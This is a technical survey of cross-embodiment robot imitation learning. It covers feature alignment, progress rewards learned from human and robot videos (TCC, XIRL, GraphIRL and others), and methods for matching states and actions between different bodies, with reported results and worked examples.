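In the main test, a robot had to put a toy in an open drawer and close it. The robot's 144 demonstrations covered three quarters of a 24-drawer cabinet, and an hour of human data covered all of it.

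| What the extra loss aligns | Success on drawers in the robot's data | Success on drawers only in the human data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 0% |
| Features alone | 33% | 17% |
| Features and actions, comparing movements step by step | 14% | 17% |
| Features and actions, comparing movements with time warping | 47% | 33% |

People moved two to three times faster than the robot, so a step-by-step comparison often picks the wrong clips. Aligning the clips it picked did worse on the familiar drawers than aligning nothing. Each result in the last column comes from only 12 attempts, so 33% against 17% means four successes against two. The full method also did better than plain co-training at folding shirts (72% against 33%) and at scooping coffee into an unfamiliar container in an unfamiliar scene (27% against 0%).

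Pairing clips by similar movement is itself a choice about which clips correspond. In the pen example, a hand carrying all five pens to the cup follows much the same path as a gripper carrying one, so the program could easily pair those clips even though the gripper still has four pens to fetch. Punamiya and colleagues also expect their measure of similarity to be less informative when one policy has to learn many tasks.

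### Where UniLatent fits

*UniLatent* (2026) also aligns features so that a policy can move between bodies, but it belongs with the methods that use paired data. It renders two robot arms in simulation with their grippers in the same position, in front of the same scene. It then trains an encoder $E_S$ for the source robot to reproduce the features that a fixed encoder $E_T$ gives the target robot:

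$$\lVert E_S(o^S) - E_T(o^T)\rVert^2.$$

There is no domain classifier. Each pair specifies what should match, so the features can't align by pairing left with right. They also can't become uninformative, because the target encoder is fixed. The alignment uses no success labels, so domain can't be confused with success.

Policies trained on one simulated arm succeeded 76.0% of the time on two others, compared with 44.5% for a version that translated the images instead. On a real robot, *UniLatent* succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts after fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task, compared with 11 for training on those demonstrations alone.

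The method needs a computer model of each robot and a rule for which gripper positions count as the same. This is simple for the seven-joint arms with two-fingered grippers in these tests. For a human hand, someone would first have to decide which gripper position corresponds to five curled fingers.

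## Rewarding task progress learned from several bodies

A hand and a gripper may never be in corresponding positions, but both can be halfway through a task. If a network could estimate progress from an image, its output could serve as a reward for either body. Labelling the progress in every frame by hand would take a lot of work. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by training a network on unlabelled videos of the same task. Its training rule, temporal cycle-consistency (TCC), matches a frame to one in another video and back again, and penalises the network if the return match isn't the original frame.

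### There and back between two videos

Let $u_1, \ldots, u_N$ be the embeddings of the frames in one video and $v_1, \ldots, v_M$ those in another. Training repeats these steps with random pairs of videos:

1. Pick a frame $u_i$ and compute its soft nearest neighbour in the other video. This is an average of that video's embeddings in which the closest ones count most:

$$\tilde v = \sum_{j} \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{-\lVert u_i - v_j\rVert^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert u_i - v_k\rVert^2}}.$$

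2. Compare $\tilde v$ with every frame of the first video in the same way, to get the probability of returning to each frame $k$:

$$\beta_k = \frac{e^{-\lVert \tilde v - u_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert \tilde v - u_j\rVert^2}}.$$

3. Compute the expected frame number $\mu = \sum_k \beta_k k$, and adjust the network to reduce the squared error $(\mu - i)^2$.

The soft nearest neighbour changes smoothly as the network changes, whereas an ordinary one would switch abruptly from one frame to another, which gradient-based training can't use.

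Suppose two identical videos have three frames each, with the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1 and 2. For the first frame of one video, the weights on the other video's frames are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so its soft nearest neighbour is at 0.29 instead of 0. Matching this point back to the first video gives the three frames probabilities of 0.58, 0.38 and 0.03. The match is therefore on average 0.45 frames too late, and the loss is about 0.20. If the network stretches the embeddings to 0, 3 and 6, the nearest wrong frame gets a weight of about 0.0001, and the loss is almost zero.

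If all three frames had the same embedding, every trip would end on average at the middle frame, giving the first and last frames a loss of 1 each. Reducing the loss therefore spreads out the embeddings of frames from different stages. Since every trip goes through another video, the network has to separate the frames using something that changes in both videos. It can use the number of pens in the cup, but not the colour of the hand, which stays the same throughout each video.

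The gripper's frame with two pens in the cup has no good match in a video of a hand that scoops up all five, so matching it to that video and back will probably return the wrong frame. But it has matches in other gripper videos, and training can pair videos of the same body as well as videos of different ones.

The loss checks each round trip separately, so it doesn't force the two videos to run in the same direction. If the second video's embeddings were 6, 3 and 0, its first frame would match the last frame of the first video, but every trip would return to its starting point. This is unlikely in practice because one network embeds both videos and tends to give similar images similar embeddings. *Representation Learning via Global Temporal Alignment and Cycle-Consistency* (2021) also requires the matches to follow the same overall order, and reports better alignment.

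The plain squared error has another weakness. With embeddings of 0, 1 and 2, the middle frame has a loss of zero because errors on either side cancel out, even though 42% of the probability falls on the wrong frames. Dwibedi and colleagues prefer a version that also penalises this spread,

$$\frac{(i-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \lambda \log \sigma,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the return position and $\lambda$ is a weight. They compared the versions using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when matched frames follow the same order in both videos and −1 when the order is reversed. On videos of pouring, the score was 0.85 with the variance and 0.61 without it.

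They also tested whether a simple classifier could use the embeddings to recognise the stages of an action. For golf swings and tennis serves, the classifier did as well with one labelled video as ordinary supervised training did with about 50.

### From an embedding to a reward

XIRL (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning), developed by Zakka and colleagues, applies TCC to a pool of videos from several bodies. Training doesn't require labels for which body appears in each video. XIRL uses the plain squared error, although that version scored lowest in Dwibedi and colleagues' comparison.

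After training, Zakka and colleagues freeze the encoder $\phi$ and average the embeddings of all the videos' final frames to get a goal $g$. The reward for a state $s$ is

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the embedding of the image of that state, and $\kappa$ is the average distance from a video's first frame to the goal. For the embeddings 0, 3 and 6, both $g$ and $\kappa$ are 6, so the rewards are −6, −1.5 and 0. Squaring the distance makes the first half of this task worth three times as much as the second half.

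This reward relies on every video ending in success and on the finished scenes being similar enough to average. It also relies on the distance to the goal shrinking as the task advances, which TCC encourages but doesn't guarantee. For example, if the embeddings formed a horseshoe, every trip would still return to its starting frame, but the first frame would be close to the last.

A single image must also be enough to show progress. If the task is to take a cup from a shelf, rinse it and put it back, the first and last images may be almost the same. A robot that did nothing could then earn nearly the maximum reward.

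### Sweeping with four bodies

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on X-MAGICAL, a flat simulated world seen from above, where an agent must push three blocks into a marked zone. The agent can have one of four bodies, which are a long stick, a medium stick, a short stick and a gripper with two movable arms. For each body, they trained a policy on the true reward and collected 1,000 successful demonstrations. The long stick took 48 steps on average, compared with 60 for the medium stick, 82 for the short stick and 111 for the gripper.

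In each of four experiments, the group trained the encoder on three bodies and used the resulting reward to train the fourth. They compared XIRL with four other rewards:

- distances between features from a standard image classifier
- the output of a classifier trained to recognise final frames
- Gupta and colleagues' method of matching states by time step
- a single-camera time-contrastive network.

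XIRL learned in fewer steps than these alternatives, both when the demonstrations included the learner's own body and when the encoder had never seen that body. It learned at least as quickly as an agent trained on the true reward, which is the share of blocks in the zone. That reward gives no guidance until a block reaches the zone, whereas XIRL's reward can rise as the agent approaches a block.

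This is good evidence that a progress reward can transfer between bodies, but the test made the transfer fairly easy. Every video had the same camera angle and similar-looking blocks. When the medium stick was the learner, the training videos included both a longer and a shorter stick, so the gripper is a harder test. The learners also received block positions as numbers and used images only to compute the reward.

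A further test used real videos of people pushing an object to train a simulated Sawyer arm to push a puck. XIRL learned faster than an earlier method, *Reinforcement Learning with Videos*, which needs people to label matching human and robot frames. However, the earlier method's results came from its original paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm.

It is unclear how much of XIRL's success came from the learned reward. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) note in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* that XIRL's experiments also used the environment's own reward. When they repeated the pushing task with only the learned reward, and with a goal that moved between attempts, XIRL succeeded 12.5% of the time, compared with 61% for a hand-written reward.

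Zakka and colleagues did not train a policy on a real robot, but their learned reward gave partial credit on their pen videos. When a hand left the pens in the first of the two cups, completing half the task, the final reward was about half that of a completed attempt.

### When the scene looks different

TCC compares distances within a pair of videos, so matching frames needn't have the same embedding. For example, adding a coordinate with the value 5 to every frame of one video adds 25 to every squared distance between the two videos, which leaves the matching weights unchanged. A frame showing the finished task can therefore lie far from the goal if the scene looks unfamiliar. Kumar and colleagues found that XIRL gave low rewards to successful episodes when the robot's scene looked different from those in the human videos.

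Their method, GraphIRL, removes most of the appearance before training:

1. A standard object detector draws a box around each object in a frame, including the hand or robot.
2. The program describes each object by the corners of its box and its distances to the other objects.
3. A network combines each object's description with its relations to all the others, then averages the results into one embedding.
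4. TCC trains this network, and the distance to the average final frame again provides the reward.

On X-MAGICAL, the group trained the rewards on the original blocks and then varied the blocks' colours, shapes and sizes for the learner. The gripper succeeded 58% of the time with GraphIRL and 35% with XIRL, while the long stick succeeded 99% of the time with GraphIRL and 56% with XIRL. The two methods performed similarly when the learner's scenes looked like the training scenes, so the graph seems to help mainly with changes in appearance.

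Kumar and colleagues then learned rewards from videos of people and used those rewards to train a simulated xArm, a seven-joint robot. They ran the resulting policies on a real xArm without further training, making 15 attempts at each task. The table also includes the repeated puck-pushing test.

| Task | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target, simulation | 48% | 100% | 100% |
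| Push a cube, simulation | 19% | 51% | 83% |
| Push a puck to a moving goal, simulation | 12.5% | 61% | 45.5% |
| Reach a target, real robot | 26% | 93% | 86% |
| Push a cube, real robot | 27% | 47% | 60% |
| Put a peg in a box, real robot | 6% | 60% | 53% |

GraphIRL did much better than XIRL on every task. Its lead over the hand-written reward in pushing a real cube is less certain, at nine successes to seven. The reward also had an advantage during training because the simulator supplied exact object locations, whereas a robot learning in the real world would have to rely on the detector.

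Modelling relations between objects accounted for part of the result. On simulated pushing, a network that received all the object descriptions in one list succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 80% for the full method. But boxes discard information that some tasks need. The box around an opaque mug is the same whether the mug is full or empty, so this version of GraphIRL couldn't measure progress in filling it.

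### Look-alike states, setbacks and changes of order

A robot that scans a bottle's label may hold the bottle in much the same way before and after the scan, so a reward based on one image can't distinguish these moments. If the robot could be either 20% or 80% of the way through the task, an estimator that averages the two gives 50%, which is wrong in both cases.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with REMORA, a model that keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. It then picks, from the likely levels, the one closest to its previous estimate. This lets the estimate fall after a mistake without jumping between unrelated stages.

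They trained it on 15.7 hours of recordings in which people had labelled the stages and mistakes. On a bottle-scanning task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes, choosing a level this way gave an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the median of the same predictions. The method made no useful difference on a parcel-handling task with only one mistake in 196 test recordings. An earlier estimator, SARM, had an error of 3.5 points on the bottle task, so the whole system improved less on existing work than on the median. All the recordings came from one type of robot, and they didn't use the estimates to train a policy.

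*TimeRewarder* (2025) predicts the signed time between two frames, so a change that looks like progress gets a positive value and one that looks like a setback gets a negative value. In its small test of learning across bodies, adding 20 human videos to 100 simulated robot demonstrations left performance about the same but slightly reduced the amount of practice needed.

Variation in the order of subtasks causes a different problem. If some videos show the plates cleared before the cups and others show the reverse, a network can learn to treat both halfway scenes as equal progress. If all the videos use one order, the network has no evidence that the scenes are equivalent and may give low rewards for any other order. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that alignment works when the order varies only slightly. Requiring one global order would make varied orders even harder to handle, although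 it should help when the order is fixed.

A learner will also reach states that no successful video contains, such as a table with pens scattered around an overturned cup. XIRL gives such a state whatever reward its embedding happens to produce. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a reward model on both failed and successful attempts. Its dataset has over a million recordings from people and 21 types of robot.

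Robometer labels frame $t$ of $T$ in a successful demonstration with a progress of $t/T$. That label would make little sense for a failure, so the model also learns to choose which of two recordings completes the instruction better. Robometer also plays parts of successful videos backwards to create more examples of lost progress. It was 32% better than existing models, in relative terms, at distinguishing successful attempts from poorer ones. It takes a written instruction, so a single model can score many tasks, while XIRL trains an encoder for each task.

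### Learning from demonstrations of mixed quality

Adding failed demonstrations to XIRL's training data doesn't solve the problem, because TCC treats them as further examples of the same process. The last frame of a failed video must still match a frame in a successful video that matches back to it. The easiest match is often the successful video's last frame, so training pulls the embeddings of the two final frames together.

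Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, measured how much mixed-quality demonstrations harm XIRL on X-MAGICAL. They collected 200 videos from each of three bodies, split evenly by how many blocks reached the zone, and used the learned rewards to train the medium stick. The stick consistently pushed in all three blocks when the reward came from successful videos only, but couldn't get even one block near the zone when it came from the mixed videos. They had computed the goal from images of properly completed tasks, so the failure came from the embedding. The reward learned from the mixed videos also rose sharply at the end of a failed attempt.

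They tried several ways of using human judgements of quality. X-RLHF learns a reward $\hat r$ from comparisons between pairs of videos, including videos of different bodies. It models the probability that a person prefers video $v_i$ to video $v_j$ as

$$P(v_i \succ v_j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{s\in v_i}\hat r(s),$$

and adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded preferences more probable. XIRL-Buckets sorts the videos into 18 groups of similar quality and applies TCC only within each group, so a failure never has to match a success. XTriplets learns an embedding from rankings of three videos at a time.

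| Method | Training videos and feedback | Kendall's tau | Result for the medium stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL | Successful only | 0.78 | Best of these methods |
| X-RLHF | Mixed, with 5,000 comparisons | 0.80 | Clearly below XIRL on successful videos |
| XIRL-Buckets | Mixed, with about 600 ratings | 0.52 | Slightly below X-RLHF |
| XTriplets | Mixed, with rankings of three videos | 0.44 | Poor |
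| XIRL | Mixed, no quality labels | 0.61 | Worst, with no block near the zone |

X-RLHF and XIRL-Buckets both recovered much of the lost performance. XIRL-Buckets needed far fewer judgements, which is an advantage if a person has to supply them. But a program generated all the feedback from the true reward, so these results don't show how well the methods handle people's mistakes. Another weakness of X-RLHF was that it gave little extra reward after two blocks, and the stick learned to push as many as it could at once.

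Kendall's tau here measures how closely the ranking of complete videos by total learned reward matches their ranking by true reward. It poorly predicted which reward would train a good policy. XIRL on mixed videos ranked the videos better than XIRL-Buckets did, but produced a much worse policy. A learner can spend many steps in a few states where the reward is wrong, even if those states barely affect the ranking of the test videos.

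### Rewarding movement that looks like the expert's

Some tasks have no final state to measure progress towards. A running robot repeats the same poses, and a robot balancing a pole should stay where it is. For these tasks, *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the learner when its next image is one that a model of the expert would have predicted.

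Their method, XIPER, first trains a video model $p_\theta$ to predict each frame of the expert's videos from the previous 16. A separate translation model $T_\phi$ learns to make images of the learner look like images of the expert. It doesn't need paired frames, only recordings of both bodies moving randomly. During reinforcement learning, the program translates the learner's recent images $o$ and computes the reward

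$$r_t = \ln p_\theta\big(T_\phi(o_t) \mid T_\phi(o_{t-16}),\ldots,T_\phi(o_{t-1})\big).$$

It also adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. Without this bonus, some tasks went better, but a simulated running robot did much worse.

The main experiments used eight simulated tasks in which the learner was grey and the expert orange, and three in which the learner's body was thicker. XIPER did best on nine tasks, averaged over three runs each. (The paper lists 11 tasks but reports this result as nine out of 12.) The same kind of prediction reward without translation worked reasonably well when the colour changed but failed when the body changed. A new implementation of Stadie and colleagues' adversarial method did poorly on both sets of tasks.

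The reward depends heavily on the quality of the translation. On the pole-balancing task, a modest loss of image quality made learning fail completely, probably because even a small error in the pole's angle matters so much. Random recordings may also miss states that a skilled performance requires, so the translation model may be trained on few examples of them.

Yang and colleagues checked only the reward on a real robot arm and didn't train a policy on it. They trained the prediction model on simulated expert videos, translated images of the real arm into the simulation's style, and found that the rewards followed the true task rewards closely.

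XIPER suits bodies that look different but can move in much the same way. A video model trained on a hand scooping up five pens at once would assign a low probability to a gripper carrying them to the cup in separate trips, even if every pen ended up there. XIRL's reward allows separate trips, provided that the encoder represents a partly filled cup as progress.

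## Matching states between bodies without paired examples

A progress reward shows the learner whether it is getting closer to finishing, but it still has to find the right movements by practice. It could skip much of that practice if it had a way to match its own states and actions to the demonstrator's. It could then look up what the demonstrator would do in the matching state and translate that action into one of its own. Gupta and colleagues needed paired states to learn such a match. In *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2020) work out when a match exists and how to find one from unpaired recordings.

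### Reducing one task to another

Let $M_x$ be the learner's decision process for a task and $M_y$ the demonstrator's. Define $O(s,a)$ as 1 if some optimal policy reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and 0 otherwise. A reduction from $M_x$ to $M_y$ consists of a state map $\phi$ and an action map $\psi$, both running from the learner to the demonstrator, that meet three conditions:

1. Whatever maps to an optimal choice must itself be optimal: if $O_y(\phi(s_x),\psi(a_x))=1$, then $O_x(s_x,a_x)=1$.
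2. Every state and action that the demonstrator uses optimally has at least one counterpart on the learner's side.
3. For those optimal choices, the maps respect the dynamics: acting and then translating gives the same state as translating and then acting, so $\phi(P_x(s_x,a_x)) = P_y(\phi(s_x),\psi(a_x))$.

The third condition resembles Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's rule that corresponding actions must lead to corresponding states. The first two tie the match to a task, which rules out useless correspondences such as "everything matches everything".

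Suppose the demonstrator is a robot arm with a rigid wrist that carries a cup between the left and right ends of a table. It has two states, "left" and "right", and two actions, "carry" and "wait". The learner's wrist can turn, so it can also reverse the cup's handle on the way, which gives the learner four states.

| Learner's state | After "carry" | After "carry and turn" | Demonstrator's matching state |
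|---|---|---|---|
| 1: cup left, handle in front | 3 | 4 | Left |
| 2: cup left, handle behind | 4 | 3 | Left |
| 3: cup right, handle in front | 1 | 2 | Right |
| 4: cup right, handle behind | 2 | 1 | Right |

The task is to keep the cup moving, so waiting is never optimal. Let $\phi$ ignore the handle and let $\psi$ treat both ways of carrying as "carry". From state 1, the learner can reach state 3 or 4. $\phi$ maps both to "right", which is where "carry" takes the demonstrator from "left". The other rows pass the same check, so these maps form a reduction.

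The learner can now use the demonstrator's policy $\pi_y$ through the maps:

$$\hat\pi_x = g\circ\pi_y\circ\phi,$$

where $g$ turns each demonstrator action into one of the learner actions that $\psi$ maps to it. In state 2, $\phi$ gives "left", $\pi_y$ gives "carry", and $g$ may give "carry and turn", which takes the cup to state 3.

This policy is optimal because it takes only optimal actions in every state. When the learner chooses action $a_x$ in state $s_x$, the translated action $\psi(a_x)$ is one that an optimal demonstrator chose in $\phi(s_x)$, so $O_y(\phi(s_x),\psi(a_x))=1$. The first condition then implies that $a_x$ is optimal for the learner.

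The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and no randomness in the dynamics. It also assumes that an agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. Any robot that can stand still violates this last assumption, though Kim and colleagues call their assumptions weak. The cup example violates it too, but there it is easy to check directly that the learner always keeps the cup moving.

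### When the demonstrator has more joints

Kim and colleagues call two processes alignable if a reduction exists in either direction, but their theorem covers only reductions from learner to demonstrator, where the learner has at least as many good options as the demonstrator. When robots imitate people, the reduction usually goes from demonstrator to learner. If the person has the turning wrist and the robot the rigid one, the person's four states merge into the robot's two, and the processes still count as alignable. But in this direction the first condition allows one of the person's optimal actions to map to a poor action for the robot, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the translated policy is any good.

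The robot has no joint for turning the handle round, so more data or a better algorithm would not help it learn that task. Kim and colleagues state that when a task needs joints that only the human has, the robot can neither find a meaningful correspondence nor imitate the task.

### Learning the maps

Their algorithm, generative adversarial MDP alignment (GAMA), needs demonstrations of several shared tasks by both bodies. The recordings must include actions and carry a label for the task, but they can start in different places and run at different speeds. Training works as follows:

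1. For each task $i$, clone the demonstrator's policy from its demonstrations.
2. Fit a model of the learner's dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.
3. Translate a learner state with a state map $f$, look up the demonstrator's action, and translate that action back with $g$. Use the dynamics model to predict the learner's next state, and translate this with $f$ too.
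4. Train one discriminator per task to tell these translated steps from the demonstrator's real ones.
5. Adjust $f$ and $g$ so that the translated steps fool the discriminators, and so that the composed policy chooses the same actions as the learner's own demonstrations.

In symbols, the maps minimize

$$-J(\hat\pi_x) + \lambda\, d\big(\sigma^{x\to y},\,\sigma^{y}\big),$$

where $J$ is the composed policy's performance, and $d$ compares the distribution of translated steps with that of real ones. The first term stands for the optimality conditions and the second for the dynamics condition. A second theorem shows that any maps that fully achieve both goals form a reduction, provided that $g$ never merges two actions and the demonstrator's policy uses every optimal action.

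To learn a new task, the robot needs demonstrations only from the other body. The program clones the demonstrator's policy and places it between $f$ and $g$. This gives the robot a policy without a reward function or further practice.

Kim and colleagues measured the average error of the state map in three simulated cases where the correct map was known.

| Learner and demonstrator | GAMA | Best alternative |
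|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and pendulum | 0.057 | 0.72 |
| Pendulum and pole on a cart | 0.178 | 1.62 |
| Two-link arm and the same arm from another viewpoint | 0.092 | 5.12 |

The best alternative was a linear method in the first row, Gupta and colleagues' method in the second and Liu and colleagues' in the third. The last two need paired data, which the group created with dynamic time warping. Many of those pairs were probably wrong, since some demonstrations were twice as long as others and began in different states. The large errors therefore reflect the quality of the pairs more than how well the two methods would do with good ones.

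The group then tested transfer on six problems. The learner was always a simulated two-link arm, and the shared tasks were reaching for targets. The demonstrator had noisy dynamics in one pair of problems and three links in another. In each pair, the new task was reaching for 12 distant targets in one problem and pushing a block in the other. The last two problems changed the viewpoint, by 30 degrees for reaching and by 180 degrees for tracing letters. Demonstrations that GAMA translated were about as useful to the learner as demonstrations on its own body. A version that worked from small images did similarly well.

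Stadie and colleagues' adversarial method, which uses no shared tasks, succeeded on the 30-degree problem but failed on the 180-degree one. The wider angle may not be the only reason, since the 180-degree problem required tracing letters quickly, which is harder than the reaching required at 30 degrees. The "views" were projected joint coordinates, and at 180 degrees the point $(1,1)$ became $(-1,-1)$, so hidden objects or unfamiliar pixels did not cause the failure.

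### Mirror images

A perfect reduction can still match the wrong states. In the cup example, a map that swaps the two sides, so that the learner's "cup left" matches the demonstrator's "right", still meets all three conditions, because carrying the cup back and forth looks the same in a mirror. More recordings of this task would not help determine which map is correct, and the learner would perform the task perfectly with either.

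The mistake shows up in a task that treats the sides differently, such as bringing the cup to the right end and leaving it there. With the swapped map, a learner whose cup is already on the right looks up what the demonstrator does with a cup on the left, and so carries its own cup away from the right end. If both bodies had demonstrated this task during training, the swapped map would have failed the first condition, leaving only the correct map.

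Kim and colleagues explain that, in general, the usable maps are those that fit every shared task, so adding tasks tends to leave fewer of them. A new task helps only if it breaks a symmetry that the others share. Task labels also matter, because pooling equal numbers of "bring it left" and "bring it right" recordings under one label would restore the symmetry, and the swapped map would fit again.

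### Using states alone

GAMA needs the demonstrator's actions, which videos do not contain. In *Cross-domain Imitation from Observations*, Raychaudhuri, Paul and colleagues (2021) introduce xDIO, which still uses shared tasks but needs only the demonstrator's states. It learns one map from the demonstrator's states to the learner's and another map back. Discriminators check that translated pairs of successive states look like real ones, and a cycle-consistency loss penalizes differences between a state and the result of mapping it to the other body and back.

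Like temporal cycle-consistency, these checks allow a map that sends the start of a task to its end. Raychaudhuri and colleagues therefore train a network for each body to predict a state's position in time, $\gamma^{H-t}$, where $H-t$ is the number of steps left. The translated state must have the same position as the original. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state ten steps from the end scores 0.35 and the final state scores 1, so the map can no longer pair them.

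This rules out swapping beginnings and ends, but not left and right, since a mirrored movement takes just as long. The formula also counts steps instead of the share of the task completed. If the learner needs 40 steps where the demonstrator needs 20, their halfway states score 0.12 and 0.35. Demonstrations in the tests differed in length by a factor of up to 1.5, so they provide little evidence about gaps as large as the one between a hand and a set of clamps.

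The program translates the new task's demonstrations, then fills in the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model trained on the learner's random movements. It then trains a policy on the result by behavioral cloning. On six simulated problems, the policies scored between 0.78 and 1.00, where 1 is the expert's performance, while the best alternative on each problem scored between 0.30 and 0.86. The hardest problem was getting a four-legged robot to imitate a six-legged one. When a two-legged "cheetah" imitated a four-legged robot, removing the check on temporal position cut the score from 1.00 to 0.43.

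### Using random movement

Both GAMA and xDIO depend on tasks that the two bodies can already perform. In *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) mostly avoid this requirement by collecting data while both robots move at random. The data are triples of a state (or image), an action and the next state.

Their method learns a map $G$ from the learner's observations to the demonstrator's states and a map $H$ from the learner's actions to the demonstrator's. It also trains a model $F$ of the demonstrator's dynamics. The main loss is

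$$\big\lVert G(x_{t+1}) - F\big(G(x_t),\,H(x_t,a_t)\big)\big\rVert_1.$$

Moving the learner and then translating its new state should give the same result as translating its original state and then predicting the demonstrator's movement. The program trains the movement predictor $F$ beforehand and freezes it, because otherwise $F$ and the state translator $G$ could make the loss zero by outputting zero for everything. Discriminators keep the translated states and actions realistic, and another map translates the demonstrator's actions back into actions for the learner.

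This loss uses a version of GAMA's dynamics condition without an optimality condition. The resulting maps should therefore be useful for many tasks, but there is no proof that a policy transferred through them stays optimal. In simulation, a policy that scored 6,270 on a two-legged cheetah scored 2,471 on a three-legged one without further training. With ordinary cycle-consistency, which ignores dynamics, the transferred policy scored −43. In a transfer between swimming robots, the score fell from 366 with three limbs to 204 with four.

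A matching that mirrors both states and actions also satisfies this loss. Zhang and colleagues avoid many wrong solutions by starting from an action map in which joints that both bodies have use the same actions and an extra joint copies its nearest neighbour. Such a map is easy to write down when one body has an extra leg, but harder when matching a hand to a gripper.

The real-robot test matched a real xArm to a simulated version of the same arm, not to a different body. From 11,000 unlabelled steps of video and action, the method learned to estimate the real gripper's position in simulation. Its average error on random movements was 0.025, compared with 0.18 for ordinary cycle-consistency. Both versions of the arm accepted the same commands, which rules out a mirrored map, because under such a map the same command would move the two arms in opposite directions.

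### Comparing distances inside each body

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, need neither shared tasks nor a map between the two spaces. They compare the distances among the demonstrator's own states with the distances among the learner's. With $z_i$ for the demonstrator's state and action at step $i$ and $w_j$ for the learner's at step $j$, the squared Gromov–Wasserstein distance is

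$$\min_{u}\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|d_E(z_i,z_{i'})-d_A(w_j,w_{j'})\big|^2\,u_{ij}\,u_{i'j'},$$

where $u_{ij}$ is the weight of the match between steps $i$ and $j$.

Suppose the demonstrator visits positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line. The distances between them are 1, 2 and 3. A learner that visits 10, 11 and 13 has the same distances, so it matches perfectly. One that visits 10, 11 and 12 has distances of 1, 1 and 2, and the formula gives about 0.44. But a learner that visits −10, −11 and −13 also matches perfectly. So does one that visits 13, 11 and 10, because the formula ignores the order of the steps.

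The method divides this mismatch among the learner's steps and uses the negative of each step's share as its reward for reinforcement learning. It recalculates the reward for each attempt by comparing the attempt with one demonstration, so it produces a policy rather than a reusable description of the task.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that if the two processes are identical apart from a distance-preserving change of coordinates, the method finds a policy that is optimal up to such a change. In a maze that mirrored the demonstrator's, the learner still reached the goal. But when a simulated two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah, it ran forwards or backwards depending on the random seed. The researchers suggest trying several seeds, but then someone has to recognise which result is right. One known match between the bodies might be enough to identify it. *Optimal Transport Meets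 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, mentions a form of optimal transport that can use a few such matches.

Choosing a distance also means deciding again what to copy. In the example of the two arms with links of 1.0 m and 0.6 m, if the distances compare joint angles, the shorter arm matches perfectly by copying every angle. If they compare hand positions, the same movement is a poor match because all its distances are 40% too short. Fickinger and colleagues use Euclidean distance between states and actions, so what the learner copies depends on which coordinates the simulator happens to use.

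| Method | What it needs from the demonstrator | Shared tasks | Learner's own practice | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMA | States and actions | Yes | None beyond its demonstrations | An optimal policy if the maps are a reduction for the new task |
| xDIO | States | Yes | Random movement | None |
| Dynamics cycle-consistency | Random movement with actions, and a trained policy | Usually none | Random movement | None |
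| Gromov–Wasserstein | One demonstration with states and actions | No | Reinforcement learning | An optimal policy up to symmetry, if the processes have the same geometry |

xDIO's requirements are the easiest to meet for a robot that watches people, but its experiments used exact joint states, which a video of a person does not provide either.

### Matching whole skills

A hand and a gripper may share few states and still both open a drawer. *XSkill* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore matches short video clips instead of single states. A network turns each clip into an embedding and assigns it to a set of "prototypes", learned vectors that each stand for a skill.

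The network could end up using one set of prototypes for people and another for robots. To prevent this, each training batch contains clips of only one body, and the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm spreads them evenly over all the prototypes. With eight human clips and four prototypes, each prototype gets the equivalent of two clips, and a batch of robot clips is spread evenly over the same four. Even with this balancing, human clips of opening a drawer could share a prototype with robot clips of closing it. To match the right clips, the method relies on a single network giving similar embeddings to clips with similar effects.

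The robot then learns a policy from its own demonstrations alone, with a skill embedding as an extra input. To perform a new task, it converts a human video into a sequence of skills. A second network compares this sequence with the robot's current camera image and picks the next skill, so the robot can try again if, for example, it fails to switch on a light. In the real kitchen tests, each of the 175 human and 175 robot demonstrations covered three of four subtasks, and the robot had to carry out new combinations after seeing one human video. Xu and colleagues report that the shared prototypes helped with both transfer and new combinations.

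The balancing step works best if both sets of videos contain a similar mix of skills. If no robot video shows an oven opening, clips of some other skill have to fill that prototype. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *UniSkill*, make a similar criticism and remove the prototypes altogether. One network compresses the change between two frames into a skill vector $z$, and another predicts the later frame from the earlier one and $z$:

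$$z_t = ISD(I_t, I_{t+k}), \qquad I_{t+k} \approx FSD(I_t, z_t).$$

The vector is too small to store the later image, so it has to encode what changed. The first network also estimates depth, so it depends less on how a hand or gripper looks. Training can use any video of people or robots, without labels or shared tasks. The policy itself learns only from robot demonstrations, with $z$ computed from the robot's own videos.

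On real tabletop tasks, UniSkill followed human videos better than the alternatives. XSkill had no successes until it received 100 human demonstrations per task from the same scene, and even then it failed to imitate human videos. Adding more robot datasets improved UniSkill's performance by 20%, and adding large human datasets improved it by a further 15%. UniSkill could also chain tasks it had learned separately, while a policy that followed goal images from the video failed every time.

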